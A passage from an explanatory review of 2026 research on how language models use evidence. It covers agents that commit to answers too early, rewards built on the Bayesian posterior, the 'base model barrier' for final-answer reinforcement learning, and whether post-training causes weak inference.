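Some newer models have little of this problem when they can reason first. In a version of the table task with three features per case, GPT-5.5 lost 2.2% of the maximum through poor choices when it answered immediately, and nothing measurable with a medium amount of reasoning. Its remaining loss came from its beliefs, but the scoring may partly overstate that loss, because the "correct" probability depended on how many features a case had and the prompt didn't mention this rule. When the researchers instead used the frequency among exactly matching cases as the correct probability, average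 losses across the models fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five.

### A reward based on the evidence

An agent that can look for more evidence also has to decide when it has enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that stop too early. In one of its games, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 each have a 50% chance of hiding it. The agent should lift another cup. If it guesses cup 4 instead, it will be right half the time, and when it is right, a reward for the final answer will be the same as if it had looked.

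Over many games, such a reward favours looking, because a guess succeeds half the time and an agent that looks can succeed almost every time. But it teaches this only weakly. The GRPO training method compares whole games and gives every step in a game the same credit, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as the two useful lifts before it. If the agent loses every game in a group, it learns nothing from that group, and this still happened in 19% to 53% of groups after 50 rounds of training, depending on the model. Looking also helps only if the agent correctly reads what it finds.

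Rewarding the agent's stated belief according to the hidden truth doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, and a judge who knows where it is scores the share of the agent's claims that are true. "Cup 2 or cup 4" always scores 1/2, because one of the two cups is right. "Cup 4" scores 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so honest uncertainty earns no more than a confident guess.

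Sin and colleagues use the fact that the simulator knows the rules of the game. After each observation, it can calculate the exact posterior, and a program that plans ahead from this posterior serves as the teacher. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take it:

| Action after lifting cups 1 and 3 | Reward if the cylinder is under cup 2 | Reward if it is under cup 4 |
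|---|---|---|
| Lift cup 2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −7.42 |

A reward of −7.42 means the teacher would answer "cup 4" at that point about 0.06% of the time. The guess gets the same low reward whether or not it is right.

The team trained three small vision-language models on a set of games called HiddenGames, and also tested them on two benchmarks they had never seen. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window. In RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in a simulated kitchen. These are averages over the three models:

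| Accuracy | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 17% | 35% |
| Before training, stating beliefs | 29% | 21% | 38% |
| Reward for the final answer (GRPO) | 27% | 15% | 32% |
| Reward for the final answer, plus a judge who knows the truth | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| Reward based on the evidence | 39% | 30% | 59% |

The evidence-based reward worked best on average, including on the new benchmarks. However, the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents trained with the evidence-based reward also stated their beliefs before acting, and the teacher made some of the moves during their training.

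Before each action, the agent stated its beliefs by listing the answers it still considered possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, untrained agents answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time.

The trained agents did better because they collected more evidence before answering, which largely corrected one form of premature commitment. Their lists of possible answers did not become consistently more accurate, they didn't choose more informative observations, and their answers were no more accurate than before when given the same amount of evidence. In the tabletop games, once a trained agent's list had shrunk to one answer, it gave that answer on about 79% of turns, whether or not the evidence justified it.

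Rewarding only the accuracy of the list didn't help either. One of the models fell from 34% to 20% on RoboQuest after such training. Similarly, more accurate beliefs often failed to produce better decisions in Qwen3-8B.

A simple change to the scaffold helped much less than the training did. Prompting untrained agents to check their evidence before the scaffold accepted an answer raised accuracy on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 points, but changed it by at most 2 points on the other two benchmarks. In the tabletop games, the agents mostly repeated their answer.

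### What rewards for final answers can't cheaply teach

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze how this limits training when the right response is rare. They call the limit the "base model barrier", where the base model is the pretrained model.

Suppose a correct response takes 20 steps, and only one of the ten options at each step is right. A model that chooses at random gets the whole response right about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward if only completely correct responses earn one. If a verifier checks every step, the model can find the first correct step in about ten tries, keep it and go on to the next, finishing in about 200 tries. With N steps and k options per step, the number of tries grows as kᴺ when only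 the complete response is rewarded, but as N × k when each step is.

Real models are much better than chance on some prompts and no better on others. To describe this, the paper defines a "likelihood quantile". For an error rate of 10%, this is the model's probability of responding correctly to a prompt at the boundary between its worst 10% of prompts and the rest. The number of rewards needed to reach a given error rate grows with 1 divided by this quantile.

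A model might give the right response at least 1% of the time on 95% of prompts, but only once in 10²⁰ attempts on the other 5%. Training could feasibly cut its error rate to 10%, because it could ignore that 5%. Cutting the rate to 1% would take too much training, because the model would have to improve on most of those prompts.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no method of learning from final-answer rewards avoids this problem. Step-by-step rewards avoid it because the model only has to find the next correct step once the earlier ones are right. The theory covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. It also assumes that the step-by-step rewards are accurate, and leaves open how to learn such rewards efficiently.

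In a small simulation with 128-token responses, final-answer rewards left the success rate on the hardest prompts at zero, while step-by-step rewards raised it. On 500 mathematics problems, post-training generally raised Qwen3-8B's success rates, but both the pretrained and post-trained versions had a group of problems that they never solved in 64 attempts. This second result is weaker support for the theory, because 64 attempts can't distinguish a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries from one it would never solve, and once in a thousand is often enough for reinforcement learning.

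The theory fits Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown results, in which Llama needed examples of checking before reinforcement learning helped it much. Demonstrations avoid the barrier because they show the model the right behaviour even if it would never have produced it, and Bayesian teaching has the same advantage. But Bayesian teaching and the evidence-based reward both need a program that can calculate the correct posterior, at least for the training tasks. In most real investigations, nobody can calculate it, so these methods will be useful there only if what a model learns in simulations carries over.

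### From cure to cause

Training removed part of the failure, so the transformer design didn't make that part unavoidable, but the design could still cause some of what remained. Gemma reached 76% in the flight task when 81% was possible, and the agents in Pro-Worlds solved about 30% of games that the teacher always solved. More training might close these gaps. In Pro-Worlds, the agents' poor reading of images probably contributes to the gap.

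The fact that more post-training reduced the failure doesn't show that post-training caused it. Fine-tuning on the Bayesian Assistant's answers could help a model that had never learned to infer preferences, or one that had learned to in pretraining and lost the ability in instruction tuning. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers behind Bayesian teaching, present their result as a demonstration of how much post-training can achieve. The experiment supports that claim about the remedy.

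Finding the cause requires testing models before post-training. Qiu and colleagues did this, and the pretrained models did not do meaningfully better in the flight task than the instruction-tuned ones. This makes it less likely that instruction tuning had destroyed an existing ability, although a pretrained model may also do badly because it doesn't follow the instructions. The original Gemma also lacked a readable belief, which suggests that it had never learned this kind of inference. But that Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, and a simple regression can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

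Comparing the two trained versions of Gemma helps identify causes because they started from the same network, practised on the same task and differed only in the recommended answers they were trained on. The version trained on correct answers used less of the information it had about the user than the other did. Training on correct answers is standard practice, so ordinary post-training may leave models worse at using evidence than they could be. Both versions still did much better than the original, so the training didn't make Gemma worse.

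The kind of training that works can indicate what the model could do beforehand. If a reward for final answers teaches a model to carry out long and careful investigations, the model must already have done so occasionally, because training can only reinforce behavior that occurs. Success through imitation doesn't support the same conclusion unless the model produced the examples itself, as Qwen3-32B did when Jhaveri and colleagues trained it on its own games. Examples from another source may have supplied the whole skill.

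The models trained in these experiments had at most about 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or those trained to reason at length. Such models may start with a different problem, since GPT-5.5 made no errors in the simplest versions of the table task when it could reason first.
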